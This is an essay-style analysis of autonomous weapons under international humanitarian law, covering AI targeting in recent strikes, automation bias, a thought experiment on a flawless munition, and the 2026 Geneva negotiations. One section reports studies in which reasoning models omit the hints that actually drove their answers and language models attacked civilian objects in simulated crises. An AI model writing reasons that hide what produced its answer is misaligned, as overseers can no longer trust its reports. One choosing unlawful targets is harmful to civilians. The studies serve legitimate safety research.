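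Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. The system can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

### What an approval is worth

On the effects-based reading, a review matters because it removes errors. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are civilian. A quick review removes 5 of the civilian targets, and a careful one removes 60 but also rejects 40 lawful targets. The careful review leaves 40 unlawful targets instead of 95, so a lawyer who cares only about effects has a strong reason to demand it. On this reading, how long the officer thinks is irrelevant only where more thought would not improve the results.

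As with the operator of a ship's gun, under the effects-based reading a military could drop a review that catches no errors, or replace it with a second program that removed 80 of them. The human-judgement reading would still require an officer to decide, so the military would have to make her review effective.

On either reading, a good average does not excuse a failure to verify a particular target. Even if the school had been the only wrong target among the first 1,000, the attacker still had to do everything feasible to verify it, and recent images would have raised an obvious doubt. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that a military relying on decision-support systems must also verify that those systems are accurate and reliable. Supporters of both readings could accept that.

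The human-judgement reading also has a problem, because "a human decides" describes both a careful commander and someone who clicks "approve" every 20 seconds. Cooper's assurance and the IDF's account of its procedures do not rule out such rapid approval. If a signature is enough, a military can meet the requirement by paying someone to sign, which would give prosecutors an identifiable person but would not benefit civilians.

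### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. A person with this bias may follow the system even when other information contradicts it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for this tendency in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features were hidden.

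After each answer, most participants received a recommendation, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested or as still in training, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct. Participants in a control condition got no advice and could not change their answers.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the algorithm was described as well tested. The estimated chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers did not vary anyone's knowledge of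 AI, so this pattern does not prove that training would change behaviour, but it is a reason to doubt that a one-day course would make officers more cautious.

The 23 per cent includes people who switched to a correct answer, so it doesn't measure bias. Participants also did little better than chance in practice, identifying an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart is often sensible to take advice. A trained analyst who is right 84 per cent of the time would lose more accuracy by deferring to a less accurate machine.

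Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by saying that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that they see no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from the public. That is reasonable for a simple visual task, but less convincing for deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group, which depends on intelligence reports and local knowledge.

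Combat also adds pressures that a survey cannot reproduce. Nobody in the experiment had a superior waiting for more targets, and ten rounds are too few to build the trust that comes when a machine has been right 200 times in a row. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the officers who reviewed Lavender's names reportedly started from the machine's answer, which probably makes it easier to agree. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a task's difficulty and a system's reputation affect how much people rely on the system, but its percentages cannot predict how often an officer would approve a wrong target.

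Two accidents in 2003, described by Horowitz and Kahn, give some evidence about trained crews. Failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths, along with human errors and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Such a practice can affect a whole unit, however alert its individual members are.

### What would count as judgement

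If a signature alone is not enough to count as human judgement, the reading that requires such judgement needs a standard for what is enough. Four possible criteria are the approver's information, time, understanding of the system and real power to refuse.

The Minab case suggests that information matters most. An officer could have studied the target record for an hour and learned only that the site was a Revolutionary Guards facility, but a minute with a recent satellite image might have saved the school. To judge a proposal, a person needs some evidence from outside the record on which the proposal is based. The IDF's written procedures meet this standard because they require analysts to examine the basis of a proposal independently.

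No fixed number of seconds would work as a standard for how long a person should spend on a target. Ten may be enough for a tank on an empty road, while a day may be too short to establish that a man is a fighter and not a policeman with the same name. We also can't tell from strike totals how long anyone spent on a target. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran long before the war. Al-Monitor reports a later pace of 300 to 500 a day. At 400 a day, 20 people working 12-hour shifts could give each target 36 minutes of one person's time if they did nothing else, but two people could give each only about three and a half.

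An officer can understand a system without following its mathematics, but she needs to know what it tends to confuse and how old its data are. An average error rate is not enough. The officers using Lavender reportedly knew that one name in ten was wrong, but they could not tell from this which names were wrong. At Minab, it would have been useful to know that Maven's label for the site came from a record that nobody had corrected for years.

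An officer's power to refuse a target may be only formal. If her superiors expect a certain number of targets a day, or hold refusals against her, she may approve a target she doubts. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Given that aim, an officer who refuses a target appears to be holding up the work.

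| Standard | Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it | Minab, as news organisations reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence | The target record was years out of date, and a correct note was in a separate tool |
| Time | About 20 seconds per target | Minutes for work on target lists; time spent on the school unknown |
| Understanding | Officers knew of the 10 per cent error rate | Some staff trusted the system too much |
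| Power to refuse | Officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" | Commanders had the authority to refuse; whether they felt free to is unknown |

IHL does not list these standards, but lawyers can derive many of them from Article 57. The duty to verify requires information and, where circumstances permit, time. It is also hard to verify a target with a tool without knowing the tool's weaknesses. A person cannot "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack if she is unable to refuse.

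An officer could meet all four standards and still approve a target without thinking. If the only reason she can give afterwards is that the system recommended it, she has at most made a judgement about the system rather than the target.

Militaries could also test reviewers before a mistake kills anyone. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. A military could add false targets to its officers' lists in the same way, with a separate safeguard to remove them before any strike. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking. If officers also approved most of the false targets, it would be far more likely that nobody is checking.

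## A weapon whose effects are always lawful

Most objections to autonomous weapons so far have been about mistakes. A drone may fail to recognise a surrender, a munition may mistake a tractor for a tank, and an officer in a hurry may approve a strike on a school. Suppose engineers build a munition that makes no mistakes, so that we can see what remains of the case for human judgement. It strikes only combatants, military objectives and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. It recognises every surrender, waits whenever waiting would spare someone without losing military advantage, and breaks off an attack when circumstances change.

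The hypothetical munition must also never cause excessive harm. This condition is harder to define because reasonable commanders disagree about what is excessive, so the munition holds fire whenever any reasonable commander would consider the expected harm excessive, which makes it more cautious than the law requires.

The people who use it must have good reason to believe all this. An officer who launched a perfect munition without knowing it was perfect would be much like the commander who shelled a school on a villager's word. The effects would be lawful, but she would have failed to verify her targets. In practice she could never be quite sure, because testing cannot rule out a very rare failure. The thought experiment assumes that somebody has solved this problem.

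The effects-based reading then offers no ground for objecting to the munition, and the duty to take precautions might even oblige an army to use it. The accountability argument also no longer applies, since there is no unlawful strike for anyone to answer for. *The human nature of international humanitarian law*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not speak for the organisation, notes that sceptics who doubt software will ever apply the law well enough often do not address whether the law would forbid software that did. Lawyers who would accept the flawless munition were relying on the limits of technology, and those who would still reject it need another reason.

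How much the army delegates to the weapon matters. In one version, an officer activates the munition against an armoured column in a particular valley for an hour. In another, a government switches on thousands of munitions at the start of a war and leaves them to attack whatever they lawfully may until the war ends. The effects are lawful in both. But if Article 57 requires a person to make an informed decision before each launch, as its wording suggests, the first version meets that requirement and the second probably does not.

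### Matching a rule and following it

A driver who stops at a red light only because her passenger asks her to does what traffic law requires, but not because the law requires it. Hass (2017) uses this example in *The Methods of Normativity* to explain a distinction that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew. People *conform* to a reason when they do what it requires, from any motive or by accident, and *comply* with it when they do so for that reason.

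The flawless munition always conforms to the rule of distinction. It is doubtful that it complies with the rule, in the sense of following it, because engineers could have built the munition to match the rule without including anything that treats the rule as a reason.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, similarly separated habits from rules. If the men of a village merely happen to take their hats off in church, they have a habit. If they also treat this as a standard, criticise anyone who keeps his hat on and regard the criticism as justified, they have a rule. Hart called their attitude the internal point of view. Shapiro (2006) points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that it need not involve moral conviction, since a judge may accept the law just to collect a salary. Hart contrasted it with the attitude of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys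 the law only to avoid punishment.

The bad man is not a lawbreaker, however, because law usually requires conformity, whatever the motive. A supplier who delivers on time only for fear of a lawsuit has performed the contract, and Hass notes that nobody could sue him over his motive. Hass reads Raz's theory as requiring compliance with mandatory rules, but finds that Raz wavered on this in a 1990 postscript. Hass also records the philosopher Dan Goldstick's suggestion that a rule may prescribe compliance even though conformity is enough to satisfy it. That seems right for armies, since a guard who treats prisoners decently only because his colonel is watching has not broken the law of armed conflict.

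A few rules in the law of armed conflict depend on purpose. Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A general who sent the munition against a barracks mainly to terrify the town next door might break that rule even if every strike hit a soldier. But the article only prohibits acting for a bad purpose, and the relevant purpose is the general's.

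Hart's account also suggests that an army needs people who understand the rules and enforce them, but it gives no obvious reason to involve one of them in each strike. A legal system can survive many bad men, provided that its officials accept its rules as standards. Likewise, an army takes the internal point of view if its commanders and lawyers insist that the munition respect distinction and would withdraw it if it stopped doing so.

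The reply from conformity works when a rule prescribes an outcome, such as a stationary car, but some rules prescribe thinking. A court, for example, must consider the evidence before it convicts. A judge who convicts on a coin toss has not conformed to that rule, even if the defendant is guilty and whatever the judge's motives. Supporters of the human-judgement reading therefore need not claim that people's reasons for obeying IHL matter. They can claim that Article 57 requires a person to decide, so an attack that nobody decided on does not conform to it.

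### What the officer has already decided

Defenders of the munition can grant that claim and answer that the person who launches it has deliberated. This answer is very good in the valley case, where the officer has considered how much the column matters and what the munition will and will not do. She could add nothing to the legal assessment by watching every strike on a screen, because the munition is better than she is at identifying lawful targets.

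With ordinary weapons, an officer's judgement that an attack is lawful can become outdated as circumstances change, as the preset limit on civilian deaths did once the rocket crew had fled. The flawless munition would detect such a change, so events in the valley cannot make the officer's judgement of its lawfulness outdated.

Commanders also decide whether to carry out a lawful attack, since IHL permits attacks on enemy soldiers but never requires them. Suppose that 40 soldiers are walking home across the valley two hours before an agreed ceasefire. They have not surrendered and there are no civilians nearby, so an attack would probably be lawful. Many commanders would let them go, but the munition will kill them unless someone has programmed it not to.

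The reply works for a limited attack but not for a whole war fought with unattended munitions. The officer with a one-hour mission can think beforehand about when to hold back, and exclude retreating troops. A government that leaves the munitions running for a whole war cannot foresee most of the occasions when a commander might have held back. Someone would have deliberated about the policy, but nobody would have deliberated about most of the killing it produced.

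### Rules that do not apply themselves

A soldier at a checkpoint has orders to fire only on hostile vehicles. A car speeds up as it approaches. He cannot tell from his orders whether the driver is an attacker or a frightened father, and longer orders would only give him more to interpret.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had studied how people interact with machines for three decades, put this problem to governments in Geneva in April 2016. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) argues that military rules always assume abilities they cannot fully specify, above all the ability to tell what kind of situation one is in. In her view, this "strategic vagueness" makes a rule useful in circumstances that its author could not foresee.

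Suchman argues that machines are different because their designers must state unambiguously the conditions under which the machines act. IHL does not supply such a statement. The Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little guidance. Suchman concludes that nobody can reliably encode distinction for human targets, and that lethal autonomous weapons therefore violate IHL. She excludes defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device, such as an incoming missile.

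She says her argument rests on empirical evidence, not principle. It therefore gives reasons to doubt that anyone could build the flawless munition, but none for banning it if someone did. The munition's record would be the evidence she found missing in 2016.

Suchman's premise that a designer must list the conditions for a machine's actions in advance also holds less well now. Language models act on vague instructions every day without such a list. She anticipated machine learning in a footnote, objecting that learning systems still depend on data in specified formats and cannot cope with open-ended input. That was a fair description of most systems then, but it is less true of models that take in ordinary text, photographs and video. Their behaviour in a situation unlike any in their training is still hard to predict, however.

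Her use of the computer scientist David Parnas has held up better. In the 1980s Parnas criticised the American plan for a computerised shield against nuclear missiles. Tests can establish that software does what its specification says, but not that the specification suits the conditions of a real war, with an enemy working to defeat it, so no army could be as confident in its munitions as the thought experiment requires. This is a strong argument against trusting an actual weapon, but it doesn't answer the thought experiment, which assumes that the weapon's effects are always lawful.

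Someone might go further than Suchman and hold that applying a vague rule correctly is itself judging. On that view, the flawless munition would be judging, and the remaining dispute would be whether the judge has to be human.

### A decision about each life

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that IHL implicitly requires human judgement. He separates two questions that people often treat as one, whether a machine could perform acceptably and whether it ought to make life-and-death decisions at all. For such decisions, he would accept "no automated system, and no measure of performance" as a replacement for a person. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have it advise the soldier.

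Under ICRC guidance, a soldier deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities must ask whether the act is likely to do enough harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether the civilian means it to help one side against the other. Asaro observes that the ICRC offers this as guidance for someone who has to interpret a situation, not as a formula for sorting people. He adds that distinction also involves considering the lives an attack might end. He argues that a commander may delegate the authority to use force only to another responsible human being. He also compares war with the courts, where people can challenge a rule and how it is applied. In his view, considering those challenges requires human reason.

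The point about interpretation fails here because the munition is assumed to get the hard cases right. Asaro's comparison with the courts is strong when a state acts against someone for what he has done, since a defendant can answer the charge. But a soldier in battle gets no hearing from a human enemy either. IHL allows the other side to kill him in his sleep because he belongs to the opposing army. Brehm makes a similar distinction in *Defending the Boundary*. Under human rights law, she would require a person to be engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities. IHL, by contrast, leaves some room to attack people by category, though she still wants active human control over each attack. Asaro's comparison would therefore rule out a flawless sentry that polices a border in peacetime, but it is a much weaker argument against a flawless munition in a war.

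IHL gives limited support to the ethically attractive idea that every life deserves consideration. Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh civilian lives, which the officer can do before the launch. It does not require anyone to weigh the lives of enemy soldiers, and gunners shelling a trench do not consider each person in it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that differs from IHL's rule of distinction. That objection is fair when applied to this step in Asaro's argument.

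Asaro wants a treaty, and one benefit he lists is "establishing the legal principle" that automated processes do not give human life due consideration. That is an odd benefit if the law already contains the principle. He could reply that treaties often spell out what was implicit, and he does call the treaty a clarification. But he would also let its drafters debate exemptions for borderline cases such as missile defences, which sounds more like making a new rule than clarifying existing law.

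His point about delegation is the best of the series. A commander cannot delegate authority to a munition as she would to a lieutenant, because a munition cannot bear responsibility. Whether launching it amounts to delegating authority depends on how much she leaves undecided. The officer in the valley has chosen the enemy, the place and the hour, so the munition carries out her attack. The government with the unattended war has left a machine to choose whom to attack, where and when, for as long as the fighting lasts, which looks a lot like handing over command.

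### When software gives legal reasons

In 2012 Asaro wrote that no known algorithm could draw insight from conflicting legal perspectives. A language model asked whether a bridge is a military objective can now set out the case on each side, choose one and explain the choice. If deliberating means weighing reasons and acting on the result, this at least resembles deliberation.

The resemblance could be superficial if the written reasons are not the ones that produced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Although neither model is current and the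 questions were not about war, the experiment shows how a model could write that a hotel is a lawful target because troops are using it, when another detail in the prompt had determined its answer. People also give reasons other than their real ones, so this does not prove that models never deliberate, but it does make a well-written legal opinion weak evidence that a model has deliberated.

Researchers have begun to test models on IHL. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 choose targets in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times, and the models tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on. In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models requests that plainly violated IHL.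 Most refused, but the quality of their explanations varied. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations, but the models still showed weaknesses when requests used technical language or asked for code.

Better models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the rates are a poor guide to what software can do now. The studies also measure different things. A model that refuses an unlawful request and cites the right principle may still choose an unlawful target twenty moves into a simulated war, when nobody has labelled the choice as a legal question.

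A test of deliberation would have to change one fact at a time. The model's verdict and reasons should change if troops have left the hotel, but not if only the name of the city is different. A system that passed thousands of such trials would be responding to the considerations that the law treats as relevant, and it would be hard to argue that it merely conformed to the law.

That result would be awkward for the human-judgement reading. A machine might one day supply any judgement that IHL requires. If the law still requires human judgement from an army that owns such a machine, supporters of the reading need a reason other than the quality of the deliberation. Many of them rely on the Martens Clause.

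### The Martens Clause

The Martens clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. The original version, which Saxon reproduces, was in the preamble to rules on land warfare. Until states agreed on a more complete code, it kept populations and belligerents under the protection of principles of international law that result from established usage, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Additional Protocol I has a modern version in its first article. This version covers civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers, and refers to established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

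Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of these words. A modest view is that they only restate that custom still binds states where a treaty does not cover an issue. A stronger view is that courts should use humanity and conscience to interpret unclear rules. The strongest view is that a weapon can be unlawful simply because it conflicts with humanity and conscience. Boulanin and colleagues report an argument that the clause's principles are peremptory norms, which override other rules and which states cannot set aside by agreement.

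Courts have been more cautious. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said the clause had proved effective in dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology, but it did not hold that the clause made nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. In the Kupreškić case of 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal denied that humanity and public conscience had become independent sources of law, but said they could guide the interpretation of imprecise rules.

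If the judges were right, the clause could support a requirement for human judgement where the text is already open to one, as Article 57 is, but it could hardly create a ban by itself. The flawless munition in the valley arguably breaks no other rule, so a ban on it would have to come from the clause alone. States that think existing IHL covers autonomous weapons can add that there is no gap for the clause to fill.

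Human Rights Watch has done the most to develop the argument from the clause. Its report *Losing Humanity* (2012) maintains that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities needed to follow IHL and would probably contravene the clause. Its example is a soldier who must understand a person's intentions to tell a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter. The flawless munition gets such cases right. In a 2018 report, which Boulanin and colleagues discuss, the organisation argued more broadly that humanity requires compassion, emotion and ethical guidance, which machines lack. Some states and experts answer that a weapon without feelings may be more precise and therefore more humane.

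Compassion matters most when the target is lawful. In an essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell described seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could have shot at him but did not, partly because of the trousers. The munition would fire, unless engineers had programmed it to spare soldiers in that condition. They might do so, but someone would have to think of the case in advance, whereas Orwell spared the man without having planned to.

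This shows that a war fought with such munitions would lose something valuable, but not that the law protects it. Orwell would have committed no crime if he had fired. The law never obliges soldiers to spare lawful targets, so it would be strange if it required them to be *capable* of doing so.

### Dignity

Another objection, which applies even to a weapon that makes no errors, is that it is degrading for a machine to decide whether a person dies. Brehm recounts that Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, warned that removing human deliberation from such decisions could be incompatible with human dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini make the argument more specific in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019). They argue that people attacked by an autonomous weapon, combatants as well as civilians, can never appeal to the humanity they share with the other side, because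 nobody is there to receive the appeal.

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues that dignity should come first in the case for a ban, ahead of concerns such as arms races and proliferation. Those dangers would also remain if the munition were flawless, and might get worse, since everyone would want one. They matter to whether states should build it, but the rules on attacks do not address them.

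The usual reply is that a soldier under shellfire has nobody to appeal to either. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity, but finds that other weapons can too, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini can point out that a gunner could have refused to fire. But the officer who launched the munition could also have refused, and she knew more about what it would do than most gunners know about their shells.

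Dignity is also why Saxon wants people to resolve conflicts between humanity and military necessity. Yet he sees no need for human involvement in close-quarters combat, where soldiers act by instinct. This is peculiar from the victim's side, because a soldier whom staff officers discuss for a week gets a human decision, while one who meets his enemy face to face might not.

If the munition never errs and human crews sometimes do, a rule that reserves the decision for people will lead to some civilian deaths that the munition would have avoided. Anyone who defends the rule on grounds of dignity has to explain why the manner of an enemy soldier's death matters more than those civilians' lives. There may be an answer, but appealing to dignity alone is not enough, because the civilians had dignity too.

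The argument also has a legal difficulty. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions forbids outrages upon personal dignity, but it protects only people who take no active part in the hostilities, such as prisoners. IHL has no equivalent rule based on how a soldier who is a lawful target might feel about the weapon that kills him.

*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic killing by machine dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse, until moral restraint wears away. This could happen with a flawless weapon, perhaps more easily, because its users would never have a mistake to regret. Officers who had launched it every morning for three years might be poor judges of whether the war should go on. Researchers could examine these predictions about human behaviour. If they are right, they support limits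 on how armies organise such killing, but they do not make any particular strike unlawful.

### What the public thinks

The other half of the Martens Clause, public conscience, seems like something an opinion poll could measure. Most surveys find a majority against autonomous weapons, but Boulanin and colleagues ask which public and whose conscience should count, and how to guard against bias.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
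|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% opposed, 26% in favour |
| Open Roboethics initiative, 2015 | 1,002 people from 54 countries | 67% wanted an international ban |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Adults in 26 countries | 61% opposed, 22% in favour |
| Ipsos, 2020–21 | Adults in 28 countries | 62% opposed, 21% in favour |

The Open Roboethics respondents were volunteers who found the survey online, so they probably cared about the subject more than most people do. The Ipsos polls are broader, but campaigners for a ban commissioned them. In all four surveys, many respondents were presumably hearing of the idea for the first time.

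The 2018 Ipsos poll also asked opponents for their reasons. About 66 per cent said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent said that the weapons would be unaccountable. The first reason applies to the flawless munition as much as to any other. If 61 per cent of respondents were opposed and two thirds of those gave this reason, then a large minority of all respondents, about 40 per cent, objected to killing by machine as such.

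Answers also depend on the circumstances people have in mind. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, ran two survey experiments with Americans because earlier polls had asked about the weapons without giving any context. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that nobody should be too confident about what the public thinks of a technology it hardly knows. One could object that conscience is supposed to resist that kind of pressure, and that people also become more tolerant of torture when they are frightened. But a lawyer who makes that objection is judging which opinions deserve weight, and no longer relying on how many people hold them.

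An experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), *Algorithmic Aversion?*, comes closest to testing opinion on the flawless munition. They examined how far Americans' attitudes depended on worries about accidents, responsibility when something goes wrong, and the indignity of automated killing. Support depended significantly on whether people believed that the weapons made more or fewer errors than systems with human operators. They found limited evidence that concern for dignity drove opposition. Part of what polls record as public conscience is therefore probably fear of malfunction, and the public's objections might shrink if an army could show that its munition was safer than its soldiers.

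## What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

Governments make the law of armed conflict, so they could end the dispute over human judgement by agreeing on an answer. But the GGE adopts texts only by consensus, so any of the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block a sentence. As a result, the group often adopts sentences that each side can interpret in its own way.

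### Why both camps accepted the 2019 texts

In 2019 the GGE adopted 11 guiding principles and a longer report. States accepted that they must retain human responsibility, and that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines. They also agreed that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law.

The statements about responsibility and obligations require neither camp to give up its position, since a government can hold that only people owe legal duties and still let a machine do much of the work. The sentence that calls judgement "essential" ties it to compliance with IHL, so both camps can accept that too. A government that cares mainly about effects can read it as a description of current technology, just as a pilot was essential to a safe landing before automatic landing was invented. A government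 in the human-judgement camp can read it as a rule, like an aviation law that requires a pilot in the cockpit. For that government, an attack that nobody judged does not comply with IHL, even if it hits only tanks.

The 2019 texts also leave open whose judgement is essential, what it must be about, and when it must be exercised. An engineer who approves a target profile and an officer who confirms each strike both exercise judgement.

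### From "essential" to "control and human judgment"

In 2021 states asked the GGE to consider "possible measures" (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group therefore had to draft the contents of an agreement without knowing whether it would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

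The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and kept revising it until September 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the early version called human control and judgement "essential" and would have banned the use of autonomous weapons without them.

Later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegations spent part of September 2025 debating what it meant (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). In March 2026 the draft still included this as a measure to ensure compliance with IHL, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Like "appropriate levels" in the Pentagon's directive, "context-appropriate" doesn't specify how much judgement is required. One government can take it to mean that the amount varies but never falls to zero, and another that some contexts need hardly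 any.

Any of this wording could change until the end. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, begins with the statement that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a revised report and explained his changes. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech recognition, records that he had deleted an entire paragraph. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Austria noted that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. In August, the ICRC (2026) had described the paragraph as one of four that set out prohibitions.

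His reason was the difficulty of choosing a verb for a text of uncertain legal status. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, but "should" would have made existing obligations look optional. He could not find a third verb, so he left the matter to future negotiations.

In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on the human role from that day's open debate to an informal meeting in the evening, because delegations regarded them as a package. The GGE adopted its report by consensus the next day, Friday 4 September.

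He presented the result to states the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another automatic transcript, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that people may do so "directly or indirectly".

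| Text | The human role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GGE report, 2019 | Human judgement is "essential" to ensure compliance | Adopted by consensus |
| Chair's draft, 2024 | Human control and judgement are "essential"; no use without them | Draft |
| Chair's draft, March 2026 | "Context appropriate human judgment and control" is a measure to ensure compliance | Draft |
| GGE report, September 2026 | Control and human judgement are required to ensure compliance | Adopted by consensus |

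### Did the final text weaken human control?

*Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper Público, carried a headline saying that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them. The article says that 168 states agreed, 40 more than are party to the CCW, so it is not a careful source on the details. But several governments that took part made similar complaints. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and that it omitted ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch called the final text "significantly watered down" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but thought it good enough to start negotiations on.

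A small change in wording matters a good deal to the dispute between the two readings. An earlier version asked states to ensure an understanding of a weapon's use and anticipated effects. In den Bosch said on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new version asks only that the use and effects *can* be understood. The officer who sends a well-tested weapon into a district she knows nothing about might satisfy the new version, because an expert with the right data could have understood what the weapon would do there. She would not have satisfied a version that required her to understand this herself. Article 57 may still require that of her, but the GGE's text is no longer much help in showing that it does.

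The word order also changed, from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", the phrase that the American and Turkish delegates use for the final text. "Human" can describe both nouns in the first phrase, but expressly describes only judgement in the second. A timer or a geographical limit built into a munition is also a form of control. The new order may have suited the United States, whose delegates had rejected the term "human control" in March. France still told the preparatory meeting that the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems.

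States did drop guidance, a prohibition and some of the stronger verbs, so the headline was right about the details. But they kept a requirement of human judgement, which makes the headline too harsh about the principle. This time the United States delegate welcomed the paragraphs that explain "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance with IHL".

### Which reading the report favours

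The report requires human judgement, which is hard to reconcile with a pure effects-based reading, in which nobody needs to judge anything if the results are lawful. Governments that hold the middle reading can accept the whole report. So can those that hold the human-judgement reading, although they wanted more.

The report rules out less than it seems to when applied to the flawless munition. The officer who launches it for an hour against an armoured column has exercised judgement and set limits, so she meets the requirement. The government that switches on thousands of munitions for a whole war could say it exercised judgement indirectly, when it approved the design and gave the order. Supporters of a human requirement would call this an abuse of the word "judgement", but the Italian delegate's phrase does not limit how indirect the judgement may be.

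The words "to ensure compliance" are also as ambiguous as "essential" was in 2019, and a government can use that ambiguity. At the preparatory meeting, for example, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, then said that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. If each state could decide what the duty required, the duty would forbid very little.

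### A definition with loose edges

The GGE also agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, after years of trying. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes a November 2024 version that covered an "integrated combination" of weapons and components able to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The final version describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening.

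Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it seems to cover an air-defence system such as the Patriot even when its operator has chosen the manual mode. But it now requires the ability to identify targets as well as to select them. If a person marks five lorries as hostile and a munition can only choose which of them to hit, the 2026 wording might not cover the munition, although the 2024 wording would have.

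In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, the lawyer Aurel Sari criticises the definition. The Chair's draft of 5 June had used the phrase "functionally integrated technological components". Sari reads those words as limiting the definition to parts that a weapon needs to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch said that the later wording, "operating together", means the same thing and avoids terms that delegations understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because things can operate together without being designed to.

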